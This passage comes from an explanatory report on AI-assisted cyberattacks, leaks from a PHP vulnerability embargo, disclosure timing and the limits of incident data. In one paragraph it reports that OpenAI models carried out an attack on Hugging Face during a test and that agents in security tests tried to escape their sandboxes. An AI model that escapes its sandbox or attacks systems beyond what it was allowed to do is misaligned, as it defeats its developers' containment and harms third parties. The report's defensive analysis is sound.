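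Programmes for vetted defenders didn't cause this misuse, because the group used an ordinary commercial product several months before OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their 2026 access tiers. Denying permissive settings to verified defenders would not have stopped it, but better monitoring of ordinary accounts might have stopped it sooner. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could at least investigate the group and cut off its access.

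### Leaks from groups of trusted defenders

A restricted programme can lose control of a login, a copy of the model, or the model's findings. A developer can cancel a stolen login but can't recall a copied model or a finding that has become public. The PHP embargo is a well-documented example of losing control of findings. The identifiers appeared on a public forum without technical details, a Calif video with a limited demonstration came out by mistake, and Chainguard published the fix more than six hours early.

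None of these leaks explains the attempt on 17 October, because they all came later. Chainguard's release came more than five hours after the attempts at about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, so it can't explain those either. Amazon doesn't know how the earliest attacker learned of the flaws. If somebody inside the embargo told the attacker, sharing the findings with defenders helped the attacker. If the attacker discovered the flaws independently, more secrecy would have left owners just as exposed, and a faster patch would have helped more than telling fewer people.

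The people coordinating a disclosure can reduce the risk of a leak by choosing when to tell each organisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each informed organisation has a 0.1% chance per day of leaking the secret, independently of the others. If 20 organisations know for all 71 days, the chance of at least one leak is 76%. If only three know for the first 64 days, while they write the patch, and all 20 know for the last week, the chance falls to 28%.

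Late notice gives the other 17 organisations less time to prepare. Linux distributions received PHP's patches in advance so they could have packages ready, and Cloudflare needed to know enough to write its firewall rules. A company that can protect millions of sites with one change should probably get notice early, while one that will only patch its own systems can wait until the last few days.

Restricting who can use a model also doesn't ensure that the developer controls it. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test, so no outsider needed a stolen login. In October, OpenAI moved the training of its frontier models offline after agents in security tests tried to escape their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Developers create this risk when they build and test a powerful model, whether or not they later share it with defenders.

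### Why incident reports can't give rates

Nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed, because the numbers of attempts and break-ins aren't available. A site that installed the PHP patch on 21 October may have avoided a break-in, but there would be no record of an attack that was prevented. The small number of confirmed break-ins could mean that the flaws were hard to exploit, that the shutdowns and quick patching worked, or that some owners haven't noticed an intruder yet. Card told ITPro that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but that "nobody can see the whole internet".

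Counts of attempts can't fill the gap. Most of the millions of attempts that Cloudflare recorded probably came from automated programs that try the same thing on many sites, and one person can produce a million attempts as easily as a thousand. Even experts sometimes mistake an attempt for a success. Sophos, a security company, reported a successful PHP attack on a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October, after further analysis found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

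Telling whether an attacker used AI is harder still. A victim usually sees only the exploit, and one written by a model may look the same as one written by a person. Investigators learned about the models used against Palo Alto's devices because they found the intruders' tools, which careful attackers try to hide.

AI companies can also see misuse of their own models much more easily than anyone can see misuse of downloaded ones. Suppose attackers carry out 200 attacks with hosted models and 200 with open-weight models, and investigators detect AI use in half of the first group but only 5% of the second (invented figures). The public record would contain 100 AI attacks with hosted models and 10 with open-weight ones. A reader might conclude that hosted models are ten times as dangerous, although attackers used both equally often. Better monitoring by AI companies would widen this gap in the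 record.

Researchers who run decoy servers could use them to calculate some useful rates, because they know how many servers they have and when each one was online. If Amazon or VulnCheck tracked every serious flaw and recorded the time from patch to first working attack, if there was one, they could measure whether that delay is shrinking. They would still not learn how many companies had lost data or how many attackers had used AI.
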